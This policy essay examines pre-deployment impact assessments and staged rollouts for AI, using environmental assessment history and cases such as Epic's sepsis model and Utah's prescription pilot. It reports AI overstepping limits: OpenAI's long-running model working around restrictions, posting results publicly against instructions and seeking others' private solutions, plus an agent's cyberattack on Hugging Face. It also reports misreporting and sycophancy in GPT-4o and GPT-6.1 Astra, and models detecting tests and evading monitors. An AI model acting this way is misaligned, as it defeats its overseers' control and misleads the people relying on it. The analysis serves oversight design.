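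Agencies also rarely check what happened after a project was approved. *The Role of Monitoring and Auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Process* (Ahammed, 2007) ranks monitoring and auditing among the weakest parts of impact assessment worldwide. Australia had approved around 1,000 projects with conditions under its main environmental law when the national auditor found that the responsible department had no way of knowing how well its actions were protecting the areas concerned, according to The Canberra Times' *Regulator failing to monitor environmental laws*. Agencies have little incentive to find out because, as Harrington and colleagues point out, a follow-up study uses scarce resources and may produce embarrassing results.

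Peter Duinker, writing in the same Environment Canada volume as Culhane, argued that a quantitative forecast that turns out wrong is better than a qualitative one that can't be tested. His example was New Brunswick, which tried to protect deer by requiring logging companies to keep 60 to 70% of each wintering area under suitable tree cover. The province could check whether companies obeyed, but it had never forecast how many deer the forest would support with or without the requirement. The companies therefore bore the cost of the rule without anyone having a good idea whether it helped the deer.

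A rule for AI could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose a regulator requires a benefits office to have an official review every refusal that its software recommends. The regulator can count the reviews, but even if the office complies fully, the regulator will know little about whether claimants are any safer unless someone predicts how many wrongful refusals the officials will catch and then measures how many they do catch.

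Culhane disputed Duinker's position, arguing that Congress did not create impact statements to give evaluators tidy data. He considered the St. Paul school forecast sensible because a school with falling enrolment clearly had room. This is a fair defence of the forecast as advice to a planner, but a weaker one if permission to go ahead depends on the forecast, because someone then needs to be able to find out if it was wrong.

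Even with a numerical forecast, a deployer can mislead by choosing a measure that is easy to predict but misses the harm people care about, or by forecasting a range so wide that nothing could fall outside it. It is better to decide on the measure and the follow-up together. Fraas and colleagues recommend planning the later study when the rule is adopted, including what to measure, what data it will need and how to analyse them. Otherwise, researchers study whatever has good data, which is why so much of the evidence on the cost of regulation comes from power stations.

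### Canada's algorithmic impact assessment

Governments have since applied impact forecasting to software. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they use an automated system to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. The assessment is a scored questionnaire that forecasts the system's impact.

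Some of the questions concern the system itself, such as what data it uses and how it reaches a result. To answer others, the department has to predict how the system will affect people's rights, health and economic interests, how long the effects will last and whether anyone can reverse them. Others cover safeguards, such as consultation, checks on data quality and ways for people to challenge a decision.

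The answers produce an impact level from I to IV. The directive describes the effects at level I as reversible and brief, and those at level IV as irreversible and perpetual. A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards gets a 15% deduction from its impact score. A system with a score of 55% would be at level III without the deduction and level II with it. At level III a human must make the final decision, but at level II the software may decide without direct human involvement.

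The score therefore mixes predictions with promises. A prediction that the effects on people's health will be "moderate" is about as hard to check as the forecasts in the old impact statements. The promises are easier to check, since a department either offers a way to appeal or does not. Culhane found that agencies generally kept the promises to reduce harm that they made in environmental impact statements, and he rated 22 of the 35 measures he examined as close to what the agency had said it would do. But a department can keep a promise without reducing the harm. An appeal process protects few people if most claimants don't know the software made a mistake, and the department gets its deduction before anyone knows how well the safeguard works.

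The directive requires departments to publish the results of the assessment, monitor the system's outcomes for unintended effects and update the assessment if the system's functionality or scope changes. This is more than many of the old environmental statements required, but a department can do all of it without comparing its original answers with what happened. If it raises a system from level II to level III after two years, the new score alone does not show whether the system changed or the first assessment was wrong.

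Canada had asked for more under its environmental law. *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EA* explains that effective follow-up under the country's 1992 assessment act involved some consideration of whether impact predictions had been accurate and whether measures to reduce harm had worked. Under a similar duty for software, the department would keep its original answers, attach a measurable outcome to each important one, and publish a comparison after a fixed period. Over time, these comparisons would show whether level III systems do more harm than level II systems. Without them, the levels only sort paperwork by apparent seriousness. That sorting may be sensible, but the scoring method alone cannot show whether it is.

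### How far the record carries over to AI

Vague wording and missing follow-up arise because the organisation making the forecast gains little from being checked. This has little to do with dams as such, and there is no obvious reason why it would be different for AI.

The finding that few impacts went entirely unpredicted is less likely to apply to AI systems, because engineers had already been building highways and dams for generations by the 1970s.

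Donald Hunsaker and Donald Lee, also writing in the Environment Canada volume, examined accidents at four American energy projects. They concluded that the newer a technology is to an area, the more it needs a careful analysis of what could go wrong. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 illustrates this well, though four cases are too few to prove it.

Before the plant opened, the nuclear regulator estimated that a large loss of coolant would expose the surrounding population to a total radiation dose of about 1,100 person-rem. Estimates after the accident ranged from 300 to 3,500, with an average of 1,900, so the dose forecast was reasonable. But the plant's owners had not foreseen such a complicated accident, in which a valve stuck open and operators turned off the pumps supplying cooling water. Hunsaker and Lee thought that a more cautious analysis might have led to better monitoring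 and a less serious accident.

AI systems also change after the assessment, a problem that auditors of dams rarely face. Suppose a department assesses a system in January, its supplier updates the model in March, and officials start using it for a different benefit in June. An audit in December would compare a forecast about the January system with results from three arrangements. To explain a failed forecast, the auditor would need records of which version handled which cases.

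In other respects, AI should be easier to audit. Culhane wanted five years of data after each project. A benefits system may handle thousands of cases in a month and record every one. Forecasters can make and check a new forecast with each update, so they could get much more practice than people who forecast the effects of dams. Such checks work only for harms that appear quickly and that someone measures. They also require the department to record, before it switches to the software, how often officials make mistakes without it.

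### Assessments that help even when their forecasts fail

Impact assessments may still be useful. Ortolano and Shepard (1995) argue that an assessment forces a "hard look" at a project's effects and helps the people affected by the project to coordinate, though they acknowledge critics who think this picture ignores politics. Culhane similarly defended the American process, arguing that it made agencies think about consequences, gave their overseers alternatives to consider and exposed proposals to public criticism. He thought these benefits depended little on how many numbers a statement contained.

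An assessment can also prepare people to respond. Because of a follow-up study, staff at an experimental energy well in Louisiana already knew what to monitor and how to limit damage, so they acted quickly when salty water leaked. For this reason, Hunsaker and Lee recommended building assessments into a project's operating plans.

These benefits depend on someone using the assessment. A department that fills in a questionnaire the week before launch, after signing the contract, is unlikely to change much. An assessment is more valuable when outsiders can read it early enough to object, even if its predictions turn out to be wrong. This is a reason to require and publish assessments, but not to let their scores decide how many people a system may reach or whether a human must check its decisions.

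## AI systems that behaved differently from their pre-deployment assessments

The audits of dams and pollution rules began with a batch of forecasts and checked how many came true. Most public evidence about AI systems instead comes from single cases in which somebody noticed that a system was not behaving as its pre-deployment assessment had suggested. In the four cases below, it took between three days and about three years for someone to notice. In a fifth, OpenAI acted on a warning from pre-release tests.

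### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, to help it make better use of user feedback, its memory of past conversations and fresher data.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks the company ran before release. Automated evaluations scored the model on areas including mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff chatted with it to judge how it felt to use. Safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

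The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy. It released the model on the strength of the evaluations and the A/B test, despite the testers' unease.

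OpenAI's new ChatGPT model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of ChatGPT praising almost any idea and supporting delusions. OpenAI had started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage data and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

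The episode lasted about five days, which was long enough to expose many people because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI could act this fast because it still had the earlier version and only needed to switch back, a much smaller step than its later retirement of GPT-4o.

The A/B test was the kind of small first stage that a staged rollout requires, but it did not catch the fault. People tend to enjoy flattery, so the measure OpenAI relied on probably improved as the problem got worse. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI thinks helped make the model more agreeable. OpenAI was therefore training the model partly for the same approval that the test measured. Ten times as many testers would probably have produced the same result with more statistical confidence. A stage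 can catch a harm only if at least one of its measures gets worse when the harm occurs.

OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. This is a reason not to exempt minor updates from a deployment rule, since several exempt changes could add up to a large one. OpenAI had expected this update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance, so users had no particular reason to watch for a change.

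Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations and promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to block launches on its testers' judgement even when the A/B results look good. That last promise is hard to turn into a stop condition, because a tester's sense that a model "felt slightly off" can't be measured. A rule could instead require the deployer to record such objections and answer them in writing before expanding the release.

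### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2021, Amsterdam began trying to detect welfare fraud with an algorithm that treated applicants fairly. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Dutch officials had good reason to worry about fairness because an algorithm had played a leading role in a childcare benefits scandal. The authorities had falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and the government resigned.

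Amsterdam's Smart Check model gave each welfare application a risk score, and the city selected high-scoring applications for closer review. The model used municipal records of applicants' addresses, families, income, assets and earlier claims, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*.

Amsterdam assessed its model for bias before using it, found some, and revised the model. The revised version seemed good enough to try on real welfare applicants. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that some biases remained in this live pilot, including one against women. The investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, as reprinted by the Pulitzer Center, adds that the city found the system neither fair nor effective.

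Amsterdam's live pilot exposed a fault that earlier tests had missed, and the city dropped the system. Officials still described the model as under development in 2023, so preparation took about two years. After a public records request, the city gave the journalists several versions of the model and data on how the model had scored real applicants.

Correcting a model on test data can move a bias from one group to another. Consider an invented example with four equally large groups of honest applicants, some of whom the model wrongly flags:

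| Group | Wrongly flagged before the correction | Wrongly flagged after it |
|---|---|---|
| Men born in the country | 5% | 10% |
| Women born in the country | 15% | 20% |
| Men born abroad | 25% | 15% |
| Women born abroad | 15% | 15% |

Before the correction, the model wrongly flags 20% of people born abroad and 10% of people born in the country. Afterwards it wrongly flags 15% of each group, so an assessor who compared only places of birth would report success. But the rate for both men and women was 15% before the correction, and now it is 17.5% for women and 12.5% for men. Even an assessor who checks every group can misjudge the model if the people who apply next year differ from those in the old records.

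Unlike OpenAI with its A/B test, Amsterdam used its pilot to measure the harm it was worried about, and was willing to let the system fail the pilot after spending heavily on it. The city also asked whether the model was effective. Even a perfectly fair model would have been a poor reason to investigate anybody if it found fraud no better than the existing method.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital software, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs stop working properly. Hospitals want early warning because prompt treatment saves lives. The software gives each patient a risk score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high.

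Epic assessed its own sepsis prediction model, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) points out that health systems commonly install such tools without first checking them on their own patients.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers published an outside test in which the original model was less accurate than earlier reports had described. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* lists its AUC in that test as 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

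At these rates, for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would flag about 275 people, 33 of whom would have sepsis, and miss the other 67 cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, so the model did worse than chance in at least one setting and quite well in another.

Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons why Epic's results differed from those of outsiders. One is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by flagging what the doctor has already noticed, which is of little use to the patient. The model also generalised poorly from one hospital to another, and its developers had compared it against labels not based on clinical criteria.

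Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes this version as trained on local data with a clinical definition of sepsis. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for it at three sites. In the largest outside test so far, Wong and colleagues examined 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the developer's figures held up. It took outsiders about three years to publish this evidence.

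The results still differed a good deal from place to place:

| Health system | AUC | Visits with sepsis | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

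If Michigan used Emory's threshold, the model would catch fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. The model also ranked patients by risk more accurately at MetroHealth than in Oregon, but its alarms were more often right in Oregon because sepsis was more than three times as common there. A hospital that knew only the developer's AUC could not predict what threshold it would need or how many false alarms it would get. This is an argument for a rule that treats each hospital as a new deployment with its own first stage, even when the national figures are good.

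The second version did better than the first at all four systems. When Wong and colleagues set both to catch 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the first version had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the second. These figures exclude patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model makes no reliable prediction for them. Such patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Doctors were also already responding to the alerts during the study, which may have made the model look more accurate, and the study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

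Hospitals kept using the old sepsis model after the problem was discovered. In August 2025, four years after Wong's first test, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1, compared with 95 on version 2. OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o for everyone because it ran the service. Health systems, by contrast, switched sepsis models separately, and the four in the study did so at different times between 2023 and 2024. When a product runs at many sites, a deployment rule has to specify who must act when a problem is found, and by when.

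### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff limited, monitored access to a model that could work by itself for very long periods. The company had just used the model to disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had assessed the model with its existing pre-deployment evaluations, and the results did not stop the company from allowing this internal use.

In use, the model often kept looking for another way to finish a task when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. It once published its results on a public website, although its instructions were to report them only on an internal channel. Another time, it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. OpenAI found that steps that each looked acceptable could together lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.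 Evaluations for models that work in short bursts can easily miss this.

OpenAI noticed the behaviour through its own monitoring of the model's use. Its account gives no dates for the first failure or the pause, but staff had regained limited access several weeks before July 20.

During the pause, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. To test these safeguards, the company reran a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It reported no serious circumvention after restoring access.

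A limited release may have effects outside the group that has access. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries on the same benchmark cite it. This was harmless because the post described a useful technique for training small models. If it had contained something dangerous, pausing the model would not have undone the disclosure.

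### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and had a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, almost ready by the end of the month. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the company expected to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October.

In OpenAI's pre-release assessment, the new model did worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within what users had authorised and at reporting its own work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CTV News that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on those two measures (Ha, 2026, *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*).

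The security concerns that delayed a new OpenAI model came from the company's own researchers, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, as *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that evening. The problem therefore came to light before release. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it presents as its new frontier model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

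Pre-release tests probably worked here because OpenAI knew what to look for. Its long-running model had already gone beyond its instructions, and in July OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents was responsible for a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test built with that attack in mind. For GPT-4o, by contrast, OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had never built a test for it that could block a launch.

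OpenAI only had to ask whether GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than the model already on sale, which was easier than forecasting its effects on users. A rule could use the same comparison for updates even when the deployer's forecasts are unreliable. However, if the first model behaves badly, its successors can pass while behaving just as badly, and the comparison can't be used for a system with no predecessor.

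Nobody can check whether OpenAI was right to cancel, because the public has never used the model. Andrea Baronchelli told the Science Media Centre that withholding it was correct, and compared releasing it to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

### Fixing a fault or patching it

OpenAI concludes from its long-running model that its policy of limited release works. It also says that when its models improved on tests derived from real incidents, they behaved more safely in use, but it gives no figures.

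Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on his blog *thezvi*, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but he objected to the conclusion. He thinks limited release can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but is dangerous if they use it to fix symptoms one by one. In this case, he thinks the underlying problem was that the model prioritized finishing its task over its instructions and its user's obvious wishes. He doubts that a better memory for instructions would fix this, and he worries that further training of such a model could teach it to hide the tendency.

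Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI's rerun showed the new safeguards catching more bad actions, whereas he had hoped for a model that rarely attempted them. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a model attempts 100 forbidden actions a month and a monitor stops 60% of them, so 40 succeed. A better monitor that stops 95% would reduce that to five. Keeping the old monitor but retraining the model to attempt only ten would reduce it to four. These results are similar, but if the next model learns to evade half of what the monitor would have stopped, about 52 actions a month succeed after the first repair and seven after the second.

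OpenAI later published some evidence about what its models try to do, which partly answers Mowshowitz. In the test it built after the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. How fully this answers him depends on whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar situations. Fazl Barez made the general point to the Science Media Centre that a model that has learned to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may still have the problem, so developers need evidence from beyond those tests.

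Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had constructed after training and how one of them related to the Hugging Face incident. The revision also states that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. One reason is that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested. Another is that a limited number of runs may miss rare failures.

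GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse than GPT-6 Astra on staying within its authorised scope, less than a month after the perfect score. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and having it persist when a task gets hard. If she is right, making a model more persistent can bring the old problem back. That fits Mowshowitz's suspicion that the cause was still there. The episode also supports OpenAI, because the company's tests caught the regression before release. They might have missed it if the same tendency had appeared in a form nobody had thought to test.

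Limited release does seem to reveal faults that tests miss, as it did with Smart Check and the long-running model. Mowshowitz's objection applies to the next step, when the deployer says it has repaired the system and asks to expand again. Amsterdam handled this step well by trying its corrected model on new applicants, which exposed what was still wrong. If the city had only rechecked the cases in which it first found bias, it might have kept the system.

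A rule could copy this by requiring a fresh test after every repair, on situations that the developer did not use to make the repair and preferably did not choose. For systems that act on their own, the deployer should also have to report how many forbidden actions the system attempted, including those its safeguards stopped. Without that count, a regulator cannot tell whether fewer forbidden actions were completed because the system attempted fewer or because the safeguards stopped more.

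### Why the cases give no failure rate

Four of these five systems are listed because something went wrong after people started using them. The list can't be used to estimate how often AI systems depart from their assessments, because it leaves out the systems that behaved as expected. Wood and colleagues could estimate the accuracy of British environmental forecasts because they collected predictions before looking for the outcomes.

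OpenAI reported that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the April update was one of them, OpenAI has acknowledged a serious failure in one of the five. But 20% would be a poor estimate of the failure rate, because five updates are very few, they all come from one company, and the other four may have had faults that nobody noticed, such as milder sycophancy, which OpenAI had no test for.

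The selection also makes discovery seem faster than it is, because a collection of known cases tends to leave out the failures that take longest to find. Sycophancy was obvious to anyone who chatted with the model for a few minutes. It is much harder for a single doctor to notice that a sepsis model misses two patients in three, since the doctor sees only a few such patients and has no AUC to look at. It took researchers with access to hospital records to find out. A system that slowly erodes a professional skill might go unnoticed even longer.

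Whether a case becomes public depends on who holds the evidence. OpenAI chose to publish its account of the long-running model, but other companies may have paused internal models without telling anyone. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a review of unanticipated behaviour by its models had found that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was working through petabytes of activity logs, starting with the most severe events, according to Ha. The number of known incidents will therefore probably rise as the review continues, even if the agents behave no worse than before.

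To estimate a failure rate, a regulator would need a list of every release in some category, including uneventful and cancelled ones, with the deployer's predictions fixed in advance and checked after a set period. Without that list, the regulator could wrongly conclude that a company's systems fail more often when the company is only looking harder for failures and publishing them.

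## Staged rollouts: what trials and permit schemes can detect

Unlike a collection of known failures, a staged rollout can give a failure rate, because the deployer knows how many people used the system at each stage and can report how many of them came to harm. If none did, the regulator has to decide how reassuring that is.

### What a clean stage rules out

Suppose a system harms each user with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n users all escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

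p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Users, none of them harmed | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Chance of seeing at least one case if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 83 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

A first stage of 1,000 users will almost certainly expose a fault that harms one user in 100, but will usually miss one that harms one in 10,000. If the system then reaches ten million people, the missed fault will harm about 1,000 of them.

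The same arithmetic limits how fast a deployer should expand. After a clean stage of n users, the harm rate could still be as high as 3/n, so a next stage of m users could be expected to harm as many as 3m/n people. A tenfold expansion could therefore harm about 30 people, whether it is from 1,000 users to 10,000 or from 100,000 to a million. That may be tolerable if the harm is a late benefit payment, but not if it is death. A regulator could first decide how many cases it would tolerate in the next stage, and then set the size of the stage. Tolerating six cases would allow a stage twice as large as the clean one, while tolerating only one would allow a stage a third as large.

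A stop condition also needs a numerical threshold. Suppose a regulator would accept a harm rate of one in 100,000 but orders a pause at the first case. A system that exactly meets the standard still has a 26% chance of harming someone among its first 30,000 users, so the regulator would often pause an acceptable system. One case raises the upper bound on the harm rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the harm isn't catastrophic, holding the rollout at its current size and collecting more data may be more sensible than withdrawing the system.

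The rule of three assumes that someone would notice every harm. If monitors notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. The rule also assumes that exposures are independent, but 30,000 uses by 300 people may reveal little about a harm that depends on who the user is. It also assumes that the system stays the same. After an update, the deployer can't simply add new users to the old count, because the update may introduce a fault that none of the earlier users could have encountered.

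### Harms that also happen without AI

The rule of three works best for harms that would not otherwise occur, but many of the harms that matter in a benefits office or a hospital happen anyway. Officials wrongly refuse some claims without any software, so a wrongful refusal during a pilot does not show that the software caused it. The regulator needs to know how many wrongful refusals there would have been without the system.

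In a randomised trial, the deployer decides by lot which claims the software handles, so apart from the software, the two groups differ only by chance. Comparing the months before and after the launch is unreliable because a recession or a change in the law could alter the refusal rate at the same time. Comparing offices that volunteered with offices that did not is also risky, since the volunteers may be better run.

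Comparing how often a harm occurs with and without the software usually takes far more people than the rule of three suggests. If officials wrongly refuse 5% of claims and the software raises this to 6%, a trial needs about 8,200 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a harm normally affects one person in 10,000 and the software doubles the rate, the trial needs about 235,000 people in each group. But if only the software could cause the harm, and it affected one user in 10,000, 30,000 users would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

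A deployer that intends to give the system to every site can use a stepped-wedge rollout, in which sites get it at different times, in random order. Suppose a ministry divides its benefits offices into four groups by lot and switches one group to the software every three months, starting in January. In May, two groups have the software and two do not. The ministry can compare these groups with each other and each office with its own earlier record. No office goes without the software permanently, so this is easier to defend politically than an ordinary trial.

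Randomising offices is less efficient than randomising individual claims, because claims in the same office tend to have similar outcomes. If each office handles 500 claims and differences between offices account for 1% of the variation in outcomes, a simple comparison of offices needs about six times as many claims as a trial that randomises individual claims. A stepped-wedge design recovers some of the lost efficiency by using each office's earlier record, but the analysts must allow for anything else that changed across all offices during the year. The comparison also ends in October, when the last group switches.

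### METR's trials of coding tools

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that shows why a comparison group matters even for something as easy to observe as speed. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI than without, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

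The developers had forecast that AI would make them faster, and they also thought it was doing so when it was slowing them down (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). A deployer that had asked them about their experience would have reported a benefit that did not exist. OpenAI made a related mistake in its GPT-4o test by relying on the approval of people who liked being flattered.

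METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. The experiment therefore missed the developers and tasks that probably benefit most from AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. METR thinks AI was probably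 speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" about how much.

The control group fell apart within about a year, well before the researchers could answer their question. This is a practical version of Collingridge's dilemma, because people who have adjusted to a technology will refuse to give it up for an experiment. A rule should therefore require the comparison at the start. People waiting for their turn in a staged rollout make a good control group because they have not yet had the system and have nothing to give up. This works for software that only a ministry or hospital can provide, but less well for a chatbot, because someone on the waiting list can use a competitor's.

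Neither trial measured long-run effects or harm to anyone besides the developers. Both tested tools that companies have since replaced, so the 19% slowdown is useful here as evidence about forecasts, not about what today's coding agents do.

### Harms that a stage cannot show

A short stage will miss slow harms, such as doctors' gradual loss of skill, however many users it includes. Waiting years before every expansion would have serious drawbacks, but the deployer can keep following the first users after others join. Those users will have had the system longest, so slow harms should appear among them first. To recognise such a harm, the deployer would also need to keep a small comparison group without the system for the whole period. This becomes harder to justify as the system begins to look beneficial.

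Other harms appear only when many people use a system. Suppose an AI system helps people write appeals against benefit refusals. If 1% of claimants use it, they get better appeals and nobody else notices. If everyone uses it, the number of appeals may triple and every claimant may wait a year for a hearing. A trial that randomised claimants within one office would miss this delay, because claimants without the system would wait as long as those with it. A ministry could detect it by giving the system to everyone in a few randomly chosen towns and comparing them with other towns. If a system's effects spread through a national labour market or the internet, there may be no separate place to compare.

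The upper bound also applies only to people like the first users, and later users may differ. Suppose that 10,000 people use a system without harm, so the upper bound on the rate of harm is three in 10,000. The system harms only people with a particular illness, and it harms one in 100 of them. If ten of the first users had the illness, there was about a 10% chance that any of them would be harmed. If one in ten later users has it, the system will harm one in 1,000 later users, more than three times the upper bound.

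Starting with low-risk uses can make a trial less informative about later ones. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance for organisations that use AI agents. It recommends introducing agents gradually and limiting which users, tools and systems they reach at first. This is a sensible way to limit damage, but if an organisation starts with its most experienced staff and least sensitive systems, success there is weak evidence about what will happen when inexperienced staff give the agent access to the payroll. Each new kind of user or access should count as a new stage, even if the total number of users barely changes.

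### California's driverless cars

Governments have used staged permission for years, and the economic case for testing before full release rests partly on this precedent. Guerreiro and colleagues cite tests of driverless cars and the "regulatory sandboxes" that more than 50 financial regulators have adopted since Britain introduced the idea in 2015. In a sandbox, a regulator temporarily relaxes some rules for a company and supervises it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* explains that the supervising body usually has some discretion over how to measure success. A permit scheme can therefore have clear stages but no clear test for moving from one to the next.

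California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing driverless cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. A weakness of the rules in force in 2023 was that they set no maximum crash rate for reaching the next stage, although companies knew the order of the stages and the documents they had to submit.

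In August 2023, the commission allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It found the cars unsafe for public use and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The department said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the car dragged a woman, but Cruise disputed this account. The scheme let the state act within about three weeks of a serious failure. But the regulator depended on the company for much of the evidence, so any delay or omission in Cruise's account left the cars on the road longer. A permit should give the regulator direct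 access to the raw records of a serious incident.

Waymo kept its permits and passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025. That is enough miles to compare its ordinary crashes and injuries with those of human drivers, but too few to settle how death rates compare. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three, a company would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no worse. Even then, the comparison would be fair only if the human drivers had driven on similar roads.

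### Utah's prescription pilots

In January 2026, Utah began an experiment in staged permission for AI by allowing a company called Doctronic to use an AI system to renew patients' prescriptions for common drugs. State law normally reserves this for licensed clinicians, but Utah agreed not to enforce some of its rules on professional conduct as long as Doctronic kept to its contract. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, argues that the pilot responds to a real problem, since many patients struggle to see a doctor and many long-term prescriptions change little from year to year.

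Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
- From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The system may not issue new prescriptions, change a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. The permission lasts 12 months, and either side can end it earlier for any reason.

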